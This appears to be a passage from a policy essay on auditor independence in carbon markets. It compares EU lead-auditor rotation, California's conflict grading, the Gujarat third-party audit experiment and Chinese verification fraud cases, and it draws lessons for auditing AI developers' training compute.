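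European Accreditation's reply, *Question about Rotation of EU ETS Lead Verifiers* (2025), rejected both. The three-year break is compulsory only after five consecutive years. If a lead auditor stops sooner, the only minimum break is "one year".

This is a fair reading of the text, because "consecutive" means that the count starts again after a gap. The legal text for CBAM, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), is more explicit. It requires the break after five annual verifications only if no other lead auditor has verified the installation in the meantime, so one year with a stand-in resets the count.

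For airlines, Article 43(7) sets the limit at "six annual verifications" and omits the word "consecutive", so a lead auditor who served four years, paused for one and served two more would have reached the limit. But in its aviation guidance, the European Commission interprets the limit as six consecutive verifications, which would let an airline's lead auditor serve five years out of every six.

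A three-year break is probably better than the verifier's plan, although I know of no direct test of the two arrangements. Under the verifier's plan, the stand-in has only one season to learn how the plant works, and may be the same colleague each time. If she finds an old error, she has to report the mistake of someone who will take the plant back the next year. A successor who stays for three years has more time to find such errors and less reason to leave them alone. The verifier's plan does change the person in charge more often, twice every five years, whereas five years on and three off might do so only twice in eight. The lead auditor also has a reason to keep the file in order, because a colleague will soon see it.

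The European Commission agrees with European Accreditation that the three-year break doesn't apply to a lead auditor who leaves before the end of the fifth year, but adds that the verifier must then set its own break, suited to the risks at that plant. The accreditation body assesses how the verifier does this.

The two positions are compatible. An accreditation body can't demand three years, or 2.4, but it can ask why one year is enough. One year might well be enough at a boiler house that burns only natural gas and measures it with a billing meter. It is harder to defend at a refinery where the lead auditor has accepted the same disputed sampling method since 2021. A verifier that gave every lead auditor the same one-year pause would struggle to show that it had considered each plant's risks. Still, a verifier with a plausible written reason would probably keep its plan, since the guidance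 isn't binding. (In financial audit, CEAOB, the committee of EU audit regulators, encourages authorities to enforce the spirit of the rotation rules as well.)

A better-drafted limit would allow a lead auditor to serve no more than five years in any eight. It would still permit five years of service followed by three years off. Under the verifier's plan, the lead auditor could return after the one-year pause but would have to stop again after serving a fifth year.

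### Swaps in small verifiers

Rotation is hardest for a verifier with only two lead auditors. In such a firm, one typically leads the verification while the other acts as independent reviewer. The European Commission allows them to swap roles, even if the reviewer has reviewed the same plant for five years in a row. In its ETS2 guidance, the Commission calls this "a weaker approach to familiarity risk" and expects the verifier to take further measures.

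The reviewer has probably spent less time with the plant's staff than the lead auditor has, so swapping their roles reduces familiarity. It does less to prevent self-review, where auditors check their own earlier work. Suppose the reviewer takes over at the cement works and discovers that it has used the wrong carbon factor since 2023. She approved the files for those years, so reporting the error means admitting that she missed it too. If the former lead auditor reviews her work, he would also have to admit missing the error.

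It is also unclear whether the lead auditor may serve as independent reviewer during his break. The independent review is part of the verification, and the AVR bars him from providing verification services to the plant during that time. Taken literally, the rule would require the firm to find a third qualified person, whom it could hire on an individual contract. The Commission's guidance on swaps does not address this.

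At some installations, one lead auditor verifies the emissions report and another verifies the production report. After both have served for five consecutive years, they can't swap reports, because each must take a break from the whole installation. A lead auditor also can't trade places with an auditor who has not yet qualified to lead.

### What the new lead auditor has to learn

A new lead auditor needs time to understand a plant and may miss errors that the previous one would have caught. For example, the previous lead auditor at the cement works may have known that the coal scale reads low after each winter shutdown. His successor might accept the February figures without checking them.

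The European Commission's main remedy is a good handover file. Verifiers must keep internal records of every verification anyway, and the Commission wants these to be detailed enough for a newcomer to follow. They should contain the full risk analysis, the problems found, the reasons for each decision, and an explanation of how the plant turns its measurements into reported emissions. The Commission's aviation guidance adds the results of all tests to this list, including tests that found nothing wrong. These results let a successor see which meters have and have not been tested.

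The file also passes on its author's oversights. If the old lead auditor trusted the site manager about the coal scale, the file may describe the scale as reliable, and a successor who relies on the file will repeat the mistake. But if she ignores the file, she loses most of what her predecessor learned. A sensible compromise would be to do her own risk analysis first and then compare it with the old one.

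A new lead auditor should also visit the plant, but the European Commission's regulation (the AVR) does not always require it. A site visit is compulsory the first time a verification firm checks a plant's emissions report. A change of lead auditor within the firm doesn't trigger another visit, and at certain simple plants the firm may skip visits for two years in a row. A new lead auditor could therefore take responsibility for a report on a plant she has never seen.

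### The unit of rotation for an AI developer

To apply a similar limit to compute audits, regulators would first have to decide what a lead auditor must take a break from. The EU counts an auditor's years at each installation for factories and power stations, but across the whole company for airlines and fuel suppliers. For an AI developer with a few large training runs, regulators could count by training run, data centre or company.

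If the five-year limit on lead auditors were counted separately for each training run, it would never apply, because a run usually lasts months.

Tying the limit to data centres would also be a poor choice, even though they resemble industrial plants. A developer can spread one run over several data centres and rent different ones the next year, so a lead auditor who moved from one to another would still deal with the same engineers and logging software. If two developers rented space in one building, the limit could also stop an auditor from working with a developer that was new to her.

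The company is the best unit, because the people and systems that produce the compute figure usually stay the same from one run to the next. Airlines are the closest precedent. Under the AVR, the "site" that a verifier visits at an airline is the place where the airline manages its monitoring and keeps its data, wherever its planes are.

For AI developers, the rule should treat the whole corporate group as one company. Otherwise, a developer could restart a lead auditor's count by having a different subsidiary report its next model. In aviation, the European Commission normally treats parts of an airline that use different flight designators (the codes that identify an operator to air traffic control) as separate operators, so a lead auditor could presumably move from one part to another and start a new count.

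Large training runs also don't follow a yearly schedule. Suppose a developer has runs to report in 2027, 2028, 2030, 2031 and 2033, and the same person leads every audit. Under the EU's limit for installations, she would never reach five consecutive years and could continue indefinitely. Under the CBAM wording, the gaps would not matter because nobody else had led an audit in between, so she would have to take a break after 2033. A limit of five years in any eight would also stop her from leading an audit in 2034. Counting runs instead of years could force a change too soon, since a developer that trained five large models in one year would lose its lead auditor after that year.

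For compute auditing, a limit of about five years is probably more practical at first than a shorter one, because so few people are qualified. The case for a shorter limit is that an AI developer may replace most of its chips and much of its software in five years, while a cement kiln changes little. Much of what a lead auditor has learned will be out of date anyway, so replacing her after three years would waste less knowledge than it would at a cement works. But her next job would probably be at a direct competitor, and she would know how her former client trains its models. Developers might insist on a gap between the two jobs, which would leave a scarce specialist without audits to lead.

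Rotation could nevertheless be more valuable for compute than for emissions. Without advance approval of the counting method, the first lead auditor's decision on, for example, whether to include practice text could stand for years. Her successor may be the first outsider with a good reason to question it. Having the lead auditor and the reviewer swap roles would not help, since both would already have accepted the method. Compute auditors should therefore have to bring in someone who has neither led nor reviewed an audit of that developer in recent years, even if a small firm has to hire from outside.

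## California: conflict reports to the regulator and rotation of whole firms

California's regulator reviews a verifier's ties to each client, and the whole firm has to give up the client after six years. In Europe, a verifier decides for itself whether its ties to a client are acceptable, and it can keep the client indefinitely by changing the lead auditor.

That regulator is the California Air Resources Board (CARB). It runs the state's carbon market, Cap-and-Invest, and also accredits the verifiers, which in the EU is the job of a separate body. The impartiality rules are in CARB's *Regulation for the Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, mainly in section 95133. An amended version took effect on 1 September 2026, according to CARB's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2026). But in January, CARB's *Notice of Public Hearing to Consider Proposed Amendments to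 the Regulation* (2026) proposed applying most of the changes only from the 2027 data, which companies will report in 2028. (The regulation's own term for the firm is "verification body".)

### Clearance before the work starts

A verifier that wants to check a cement works in California must first assess its own conflicts of interest with that client and send the assessment to CARB. The California Climate Action Registry (2005), a voluntary reporting programme that predated the carbon market, also reviewed the relationship between verifier and client case by case before verification could begin.

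The assessment covers the previous five years. The verifier lists all the work that it, its related companies and its team have done for the client, inside or outside California, with its value in dollars. It also has to disclose work it intends to do, name the auditors and describe any family or personal ties to the client's staff that could create a conflict. On the 11-page form, CARB's *Verification Body Conflict of Interest* (2019), the verifier also explains how it decided which of the client's related companies to include. If the client hired a consultant to engage the verifier, the consultant's ties to both companies need an assessment too.

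The verifier signs the assessment under penalty of perjury, whereas in the EU an individual's declaration normally goes only to the verifier. Once CARB considers the file complete, it has 20 days to decide whether the verifier may proceed.

Before the 2026 amendments, no verifier could start until CARB had authorised it in writing. The amendments let a verifier that rates its own conflict of interest as low start while CARB is still reviewing the assessment. This saves time in the easy cases, but a verifier that has overlooked or hidden a conflict will also rate it as low. By the time CARB objects, the verifier may have worked for several weeks, and the client may have trouble finding a replacement before the verification deadline of 10 August.

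If CARB finds after the verification that a high conflict existed, it may also set aside a favourable opinion and require the company to have its report verified again by a different firm within 90 days. The company presumably pays for the second verification, so it has a reason to ask about conflicts before it hires a verifier.

### High, medium and low

The regulation sorts every pairing of verifier and client into three grades.

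| Grade | What puts a verifier there | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | Shared managers or directors; a senior manager of one company who worked for the other in the last five years; any of 20 listed services in the last five years; a non-monetary incentive to win the contract | The verifier may not do the work |
| Medium | Anything between high and low; personal or family ties to the client's management or staff | The verifier needs a mitigation plan and CARB's approval |
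| Low | No high conflict, and other services over five years worth less than 20 percent of the proposed verification fee | The verifier may start at once |

Some of the listed services, such as designing the client's emissions database or writing its greenhouse gas procedures, would also fall under the EU's consultancy ban. Others have little to do with measuring emissions. A firm can't verify a company if it has provided legal services to it, kept its books, managed its workplace safety or defended its interests as an expert witness. Parts of the list seem to come from the rules for financial auditors. Jobs of any size count, as does work by the verifier's parent, direct subsidiaries or sister companies.

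Verifiers with a medium conflict must submit a plan to "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" it. At a minimum, the plan must show that the verifier has removed people with conflicts from the project and insulated them from it. It must also explain any changes to the firm's structure, and show that the verifier has sold any conflicted unit or moved it into an independent company, or has dropped any conflicted subcontractor. The plan must address any other source of conflict as well. CARB then weighs the nature of the earlier work, the ties between the companies and the cost of the verification.

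Suppose a verifier offers to check a Californian cement works for $60,000. Three years ago, the verifier measured noise at the edge of the site for $8,000. Noise surveys are not on the list, and $8,000 is below the limit of $12,000 (20 percent of the fee), so the conflict is low.

The verifier then learns that its sister company tested the plant's wastewater last year for $10,000. This brings the total to $18,000, or 30 percent of the fee, which makes this a medium conflict. The verifier could propose to keep everyone who did either job off the team and away from its files. CARB would probably approve, since neither job affected the emissions figures.

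Finally, an engineer at the verifier remembers that four years ago she spent two days writing the plant's coal-sampling procedure for $3,000. Writing greenhouse gas procedures is on the list of high-conflict services, so CARB must refuse the firm even if it keeps her off the team. Under the EU rules, the firm would also have to refuse the job, but it would make that decision itself.

In two years, the coal procedure will be six years old and will no longer count, even if the plant still uses it. A five-year limit is safer than the two years the European Commission recommends for former consultants, but neither limit depends on whether the old work is still relevant. For a few services, California does consider relevance, but only to excuse the verifier. Designing an information system, for example, doesn't count as a high conflict if the system plays no part in the verification.

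A verifier can pass the 20 percent test by raising its verification fee. If the fee rose from $60,000 to $95,000, the same $18,000 of other work would fall to 19 percent of the fee, and the conflict would be rated low. Fees for verification under CARB's rules don't count as other services, so a firm that earned half its income from verifying one oil company could also rate its conflict as low. The test detects dependence on a client for consultancy work but misses the harder problem of dependence on verification fees.

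### Six years for the whole firm

A company in California may not use the same verifier, or the same individual auditors, for more than six consecutive verifications or six consecutive years, whichever is shorter. It must then wait at least three years before using them again. Selling the plant does not restart the count. The earlier text also counted other audits of the same operations, such as certification of an energy management system, but the 2026 amendments appear to drop these.

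The three-year break applies whether the company has to change verifiers or chooses to. This closes a loophole that a verifier in Europe planned to use by rotating each lead auditor four years on and one year off. In California, a company that left its verifier after four years could not return to it for another three years. The drawback is that a company that finds its new verifier careless can't go back to the old one the next year.

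Verifying outside the permitted years counts as a high conflict of interest, so CARB can enforce the rotation rule when it reviews the conflict assessment, without waiting for an inspector to compare old reports.

Changing firms also means that the next verification must be a full one, normally with a site visit. Otherwise, companies need a full verification at least every three years and may choose a lighter one in between if the last full one went well. The new firm's auditors will therefore usually see the plant, whereas in Europe a new lead auditor from the same firm might not.

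However, the new auditors probably know less when they arrive. They can read earlier verification reports, but the previous firm is a competitor and has no obvious duty to hand over its working files. On the other hand, the new auditors can report an earlier mistake without having to admit that their own firm made it.

### Whether California has enough verifiers

About 800 facilities and other entities report their emissions each year, and most of them need verification, according to CARB's *Updated Informative Digest*. CARB's *Mandatory GHG Reporting* lists 29 accredited verification firms and one whose accreditation is pending. Each accredited firm therefore has at most 28 reporting entities on average. The 29 firms list 172 individual auditors in total, with two to 13 at each firm.

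Any one company has fewer firms to choose from. A team that verifies a cement works must include a specialist in process emissions, the gases released by the production process. Only 17 of the 29 firms list one, and nine of those have just one. Suppose the works has to replace its verifier, and four of the other 16 firms have advised it on emissions in the last five years. That leaves 12 candidates, some of which may be fully booked. A firm without a specialist could subcontract one, so the number may be somewhat higher. In Europe, the same plant's verifier would need only another lead auditor, whom it may already employ.

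Some of CARB's rules limit the supply of verifiers. A verifier needs at least five full-time staff, two lead auditors on staff and $4 million of professional liability insurance. It can't use a subcontractor as its independent reviewer, so the European arrangement in which one person runs a verifier and hires a reviewer would be illegal in California. New auditors also have to complete CARB's training. CARB ran the course in November 2020 and February 2024, and the next one is in February 2027, according to the verification page of its *Mandatory GHG Reporting*.

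Several verifiers, such as Trinity Consultants and Yorke Engineering, also appear to sell consulting, judging by their names. These firms have to choose between advising a client and verifying it. When a verifier's six years are up, it can start advising the former client, but it then has to wait five years after its last consulting job, instead of three, before verifying that client again. A firm that expects such work has a reason to please the client in its final year as verifier. CARB asks firms about the work they intend to do, but a firm can easily keep its plans vague.

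Under the 2026 amendments, a verifier has a high conflict of interest if it has advised the client in the last five years on complying with the state's Low Carbon Fuel Standard. The clearest complaint about a shortage of verifiers came from CCEEB, a coalition of business, labour and public leaders in California. Its *Comments regarding Proposed Amendments to the Regulation for the Mandatory Reporting* (2026) objected that "the pool of eligible verifiers is limited" while demand for verification was growing, but CARB kept the rule. The letter gives no figures, and businesses that pay for verification have an interest in a larger pool.

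I think the shortage affects some specialised plants but doesn't threaten the system as a whole. Companies have needed verification every year since 2010, and 16 of the 29 firms on CARB's list have held accreditation since 2009 or 2010. CARB does not seem to publish how many conflict assessments it rejects or how many opinions it sets aside because of conflicts. A low number could mean either that firms avoid pairings with conflicts in advance or that CARB misses them.

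### What a regulator would need to know about AI auditors

To grade conflicts among compute auditors, a regulator would first need to know which of a developer's systems produce the compute figure. An invoice for a "data pipeline review" might cover removing duplicate web pages, which has little bearing on an auditor's independence, or counting training tokens, which supplies one of the two quantities in the standard formula. CARB can tell relevant from irrelevant work because it prescribes how companies calculate their emissions. A compute regulator would need a similar standard before it could write a useful list of services.

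The regulator would also need to know what shares the auditors own. Under California's rules, a senior manager who has moved between the verifier and its client creates a high conflict of interest, but an ordinary engineer who has moved does not. In AI, a former engineer may still hold shares in her old employer worth more than she will ever earn from auditing. Shares in a competitor could also bias her, by giving her a reason to be too harsh. California's assessment covers ties to the client, so a version for compute auditing would need extra questions about the client's rivals.

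California's definition of a related company would also be too narrow for compute auditing. It covers only a direct parent, a direct subsidiary and a sister company, so it would miss a cloud provider that owns a third of an AI developer and has hired the auditor for other work. A non-profit auditor might have no parent company but depend on a donor who has invested in a developer. The regulator should therefore ask who funds the auditor and who owns large stakes in the client.

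The 20 percent test would probably put most experienced firms in the medium grade. Suppose a firm has earned $1 million over five years from testing the safety of a developer's models, and now offers to audit the developer's compute for $200,000. The safety testing was worth five times the audit fee. California excludes verification done under equivalent impartiality rules from the test, although the firm must still disclose it. A compute regulator could treat safety testing the same way if the tests met a comparable standard of independence.

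With so few firms involved, the regulator could keep a record of conflicts for every possible pairing of developer and auditor. Twelve developers and ten auditors make 120 pairs, which a small team could update each year. The regulator would then have little reason to let auditors with a low risk of conflict start work before clearance, as California now allows for emissions verifiers.

A regulator could also phase in the strictest conflict grade. The rules for California's fuel standard, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, treated certain services that would normally create a high conflict as medium until 31 August 2023, if the verifier had an adequate mitigation plan. A similar transition in compute auditing could let a firm that once gave a developer general engineering advice start auditing that developer while new auditors trained. The transition should not cover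 a firm that designed the developer's counting method. The rule should include an end date from the start, because developers and auditors would both have reasons to ask for an extension.

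## Who pays the verifier: Europe, an experiment in Gujarat, and China

In California and Europe, the company under audit picks and pays its verifier, though California's regulator can veto the choice. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers tested a system in which the company neither picked nor paid the auditor. In China's national carbon market, provincial governments organise verification and can hire firms to do it.

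### What the European rules do about the fee

Dependence on the client's fee is a known threat to impartiality, but the articles on contracts and impartiality in the European Commission's AVR (Articles 8, 9 and 43) do not regulate the fee. They set no minimum price, do not mention fees that depend on a favourable opinion, and do not cap the share of income a verifier may earn from one client, as some rules for financial auditors do. A fee payable only if the emissions report passes would almost certainly be an unacceptable risk under the general wording of Article 43, but the verifier would have to reach that conclusion itself.

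The AVR does regulate the time spent on verification. A verifier estimating the hours for a job must take into account the complexity of the plant and its monitoring plan, the materiality level, the operator's controls and where the operator keeps its data. The verifier checks this estimate again after studying the plant and records the hours in its file.

Suppose one verifier offers to check the cement works in 120 hours for €13,200, and a rival offers to do it in 70 hours for €7,700, both at €110 an hour. The works may accept the cheaper offer. But the accreditation body and the competent authority can both ask to see the rival's file, which will show the 70 hours. An official who had seen similar plants take 120 hours would have good reason to ask what the rival skipped.

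The verifier may charge for extra hours when it finds problems, but the operator pays for those hours and so has one more reason to prefer a verifier that finds little. Hourly charges also don't remove the verifier's risk of losing the next contract. If the verifier reports the 15,000 missing tonnes from the earlier example, the operator loses about €1 million, or 80 times the verifier's fee.

An operator that switches verifiers must give the new one the previous year's verification report, including any errors the old verifier reported as uncorrected. This makes it a little harder to escape a strict verifier by switching. In its quick guide, the European Commission tells operators who doubt a verifier's impartiality to complain first to the verifier and then to the accreditation body, but few operators are likely to complain that a verifier is too lenient with them.

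### Audits in Gujarat before the experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays the verifier comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They ran it with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants in one of India's most industrial states.

The High Court of Gujarat created the state's audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed unable to enforce the pollution limits. Highly polluting plants must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, for about a day each time, to measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, then sends a report to the plant and the regulator. An EU verifier mostly checks the operator's own figures, whereas an auditor in Gujarat takes the measurements itself.

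On paper, the safeguards were strict. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, half California's limit. Each audit team needed four members with degrees in specified subjects. It could audit no more than 15 plants a year and had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate, and its reports on other plants could become void.

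But the plants still chose and paid the auditors. Plants and auditors both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they had paid gave an average of 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At these prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

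Nobody involved thought the system worked. The regulator expected the audit reports to be wrong and barely reviewed them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

### What the researchers changed

The study covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for audits by private firms. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left the other 240 to hire and pay auditors as before. The reform had four parts.

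- Random assignment: the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
- Central payment: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a pool of money raised for the study. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.
- Repeat measurements: staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places for a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor. Their colleges audited only a different class of plant, so they were not competing with the firms they checked.
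- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided the difference by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its readings vary, so that they could average across pollutants measured in different units. An auditor who matched every repeat reading scored zero, but an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could also score near zero because the errors offset each other in the average.

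Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants outside the reform. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay or go to the regulator. The sample was not random, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the reform. This made it easier to compare how the same audit firms behaved in the two systems.

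### True and reported violations

The clearest evidence about the old system comes from measurements of soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within the limit, and 73 percent as between 75 and 100 percent of it. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59 percent were over the limit and only 19 percent were in that range.

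The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the repeat readings did not. Both sets would have clustered there if plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants could meet. The repeat readings also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. It was presumably cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure, even when the true number would have made the client look better.

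The following table covers all the pollutants. Its percentages follow from estimates by Duflo and colleagues for the last audit season of the experiment.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly over the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported only about a third of the violations. Pollution changes from week to week, so readings taken at different times will sometimes disagree, but chance would produce errors in both directions. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 81 percent.

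The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39 percent of their soot and dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

In each year of the experiment, between 26 and 36 percent of the plants in each group submitted no audit report, usually claiming they were not eligible. This could make the results misleading if the missing plants differed from the rest. When the researchers gave more weight to plants that resembled the missing ones, the estimated drop in false reports was 19 percentage points instead of 23, which is still large.

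The evidence suggests that the reform did not work by attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself over the two years, they found that auditors reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reform. The same comparison on the smaller set of readings with a matching repeat measurement showed a difference in the same direction, but it could be due to chance. It seems that firms capable of honest work did less of it when the plant chose and paid them.

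### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants in the reform. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the smaller drop in air pollution could be due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points. The dirtiest plants seem to have made the largest cuts, but many of them were still over the limit. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, one standard measure of organic pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30.

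The pattern makes sense given that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. A plant at six times the limit had more to fear from an honest report than a plant slightly over it. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

The reform's effect on pollution is less certain than its effect on reporting, because a few very dirty plants outside the reform account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had a record of violations and other samples also showed high pollution.

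### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Testing them separately would have needed many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts would not work on their own.

Reputation is central to their argument. When plants choose their auditors, an audit firm profits from a reputation for leniency because it attracts clients. Repeat measurements alone would leave that reputation valuable, and central payment alone would still let plants shop for a friendly auditor. Random assignment removes the reward for leniency, but if the fee is below the cost of the work, the auditor still has a reason to invent the readings. A generous fee without repeat measurements wouldn't stop a plant from bribing the auditor.

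Fear of getting caught is probably a better explanation for the auditors' greater honesty than profit, although the reform specified no penalty for inaccuracy in its first year. Auditors received 21,000 rupees more per plant than the average price under the old system, but travel, sampling and laboratory work added about 26,000 rupees in costs for a firm that had previously measured nothing. On average, such a firm would have earned more by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

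At the start of the first year, before accuracy affected their pay, auditors in the reform reported pollution 0.22 standard deviations higher than other auditors did, so the first three parts of the reform had an effect without pay for accuracy. The levels they reported drifted down, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. The researchers treat the jump as evidence that pay for accuracy had its own effect, but it began at every plant in the reform at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump.

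The researchers link the downward drift to plants polluting less. That can explain only part of the drift, which was an estimated 0.22 standard deviations a year, while actual pollution fell by about that much over the whole experiment. Auditors may also have relaxed as the first year went on and no one faced consequences for a bad score. If so, repeat checks become less effective unless auditors see that the results matter.

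The evidence that the repeat measurements had a separate effect is weaker. When the colleges began checking plants outside the reform, audit firms that had recently had a client checked started to report more accurately at those plants, presumably because they realised that a check could now happen there too.

The results come from one state, mainly from textile plants, and from a reform that everyone knew would last two years. European verifiers are more strongly supervised, and nothing in the Gujarat study suggests they falsify reports at a similar rate. But Gujarat also required auditors to be qualified, threatened to withdraw their certificates and made audit firms rotate, and these safeguards together failed while plants chose and paid the auditors.

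### China gives verification to the provinces

China opened its national carbon market in July 2021, at first only for power generation. The early rules, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *碳排放权交易管理办法（试行）* (2020), had taken effect that February. Article 26 makes each province's environmental authority responsible for organising the verification of emissions reports. The authority "may" hire firms for this through government procurement, so provinces could also do the work themselves.

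The verification result determines how many allowances the emitter must surrender. An emitter that disagrees has seven working days to ask the province for a review. A European operator that dislikes its verifier's conclusions can look for another firm the next year, but the Chinese rules give the emitter no say in who verifies its report.

The Chongqing Ecology and Environment Bureau chooses verification firms through an open call and then evaluates their work, under its *重庆市碳排放核查机构管理细则* (2025). Shanghai, which runs its own carbon market, assigns firms by industry. The Shanghai Ecology and Environment Bureau's *关于组织开展2024年度温室气体排放报告技术审核工作的通知* (2025) lists the assignments. For example, one organisation reviews steel and aviation, and another reviews construction and food. The bureau also asks companies to monitor the reviewers and gives a phone number for reporting misconduct.

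Emitters in Shanghai don't choose their reviewers, but the assignment isn't random. A steelmaker can find out in April who will review its report. If the list changes little from year to year, reviewers and companies will also get to know each other, much as they do in Europe.

### The four firms named in 2022

From October to December 2021, the Chinese environment ministry sent 31 teams to check emissions reports. In March 2022, it named four firms at fault. Hou (2022) described the ministry's findings in the China Daily article *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports*.

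Two of the firms tested coal for power companies. The carbon content of coal determines how much carbon dioxide a plant reports. At a plant emitting 525,000 tonnes a year, understating the carbon content by 5 percent would hide about 26,000 tonnes.

Zhongtan Nengtou, based in Beijing, falsified some carbon content figures and invented others. It knew that some emitters had kept no coal samples from 2019 and 2020, and suggested that they submit fake ones. When other emitters handed in samples in batches, the firm changed dates and issued reports that made it look as if it had tested coal every month. The ministry found similar false monthly reports at the Dongmei institute in Liaoning province.

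The other two firms had verified emissions reports. At SinoCarbon, also based in Beijing, people signed verification reports without taking part in the work, and the firm overlooked falsified test reports and obvious calculation errors. Staff of Qingdao Xinuo, in Shandong province, "walked around" sites and "took some photos" but did not check key documents. The firm claimed to have seen records of coal tests that did not exist.

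Reuters corrected *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* (2022) to clarify that not every accusation applied to every firm. S&P Global (2022) described the cases as ranging from incompetence to falsification.

The published accounts do not show who paid the four firms. Power companies probably paid the two that tested coal, since the testing was part of preparing the power companies' own reports. Climate Cooperation China, a programme that works on behalf of Germany's International Climate Initiative, likewise says in *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* that Zhongtan Nengtou helped companies manipulate their data.

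The provinces are more likely to have paid the two verification firms. For example, *禹州市6月份 某电厂涉温室气体排放案*, a case file from the Xuchang Ecology and Environment Bureau in Henan province, records that SinoCarbon verified a power plant's 2019 and 2020 emissions under an arrangement by the provincial authority. The file doesn't mention payment. It concerns the plant's failure to surrender enough allowances and doesn't criticize SinoCarbon's work or show that the ministry found fault with this plant's reports.

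If provinces did pay both verification firms, the cases show that government payment can remove a verifier's incentive to please the emitter without creating an incentive to work hard. An inspector on a fixed fee earns the same whether they spend an afternoon taking photographs or three days checking coal records. The ministry discovered the problem only because it sent its own teams to repeat the checks.

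The early rules made verification firms responsible for the truth of their results but set no fine for getting them wrong. An emitter that filed a false report faced a fine of only 10,000 to 30,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $4,500), although it could also lose allowances equal to the emissions it had hidden.

### The 2024 regulation

According to Climate Cooperation China, the early rules had not been enough to stop the manipulation, and the market needed a stronger legal basis. China's State Council provided one with the *碳排放权交易管理暂行条例* (2024), a national regulation on carbon trading that took effect on 1 May 2024.

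Under Article 12, the province still verifies each report and may hire an outside firm for a technical review. The province must publish the result and give it to the emitter within seven working days of finishing the verification. Article 11 allows emitters to hire firms to test their fuel and write their annual reports. Emitters therefore remain customers of the industry that reviews their reports for the government.

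Article 13 responds to this overlap by barring a firm from writing and reviewing emissions reports in the same province at the same time, even if the reports are for different power plants. In this respect it is wider than the EU's consultancy ban, which covers only the verifier's own clients. It also prevents two firms in Henan, for example, from reviewing reports that the other wrote.

The Chinese ban is narrower in other respects. It lets a firm write reports for a power company's plants in Henan and review the same company's plants in Shandong, though the firm could lose the Henan contract if its review is harsh. Article 13 doesn't mention sister companies, and the ban doesn't cover coal testing, which was central to two of the 2022 cases. The words "at the same time" might also let a firm write a report one year and work as a reviewer the next. The regulation leaves the details to the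 environment ministry, whose rules could close some of these gaps.

The penalties are much heavier than before. If a firm falsifies data in a report or review, or leaves serious defects in it, the authorities confiscate what it earned from the violation and fine it five to ten times that amount. If the firm earned less than 200,000 yuan, the fine is between 200,000 and 1 million yuan. In serious cases, the firm may no longer write or review reports.

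The individuals responsible face personal fines of up to 200,000 yuan and a five-year ban from emissions testing, reporting and review, or a lifetime ban in serious cases. A reviewer who signs a report without having worked on it therefore risks their own career as well as their employer's contract. Emitters that falsify reports also face fines and, if they refuse to correct the problem, lose at least half of the next year's allowances.

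### Whether Europe could change the payer

Under the AVR, a verifier must be independent of both the operator and the competent authority. If the authority hired verifiers directly, as Chinese provinces can, they would want to keep its business. A regional government might prefer not to learn that the region's largest employer had under-reported its emissions, and a verifier hoping to be hired again the next year could choose not to report it.

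A separate fund could avoid much of this. Operators would pay into it according to the hours of verification their plants required, and a body with no role in setting or collecting emissions obligations would assign the verifiers. The national accreditation body knows the verifiers best, but assigning them work would conflict with its job of supervising them, because suspending a firm it had just sent to 50 plants would be awkward.

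Assignment also has a drawback that mattered little in the Gujarat experiment. The plants there were mostly in one industry, so almost any certified firm could audit them. A refinery needs a verifier that understands refineries, so the lottery would have to draw from firms that are accredited for the work and have no conflicts of interest. Operators could no longer dismiss a slow or careless verifier, so they would need somewhere to complain.

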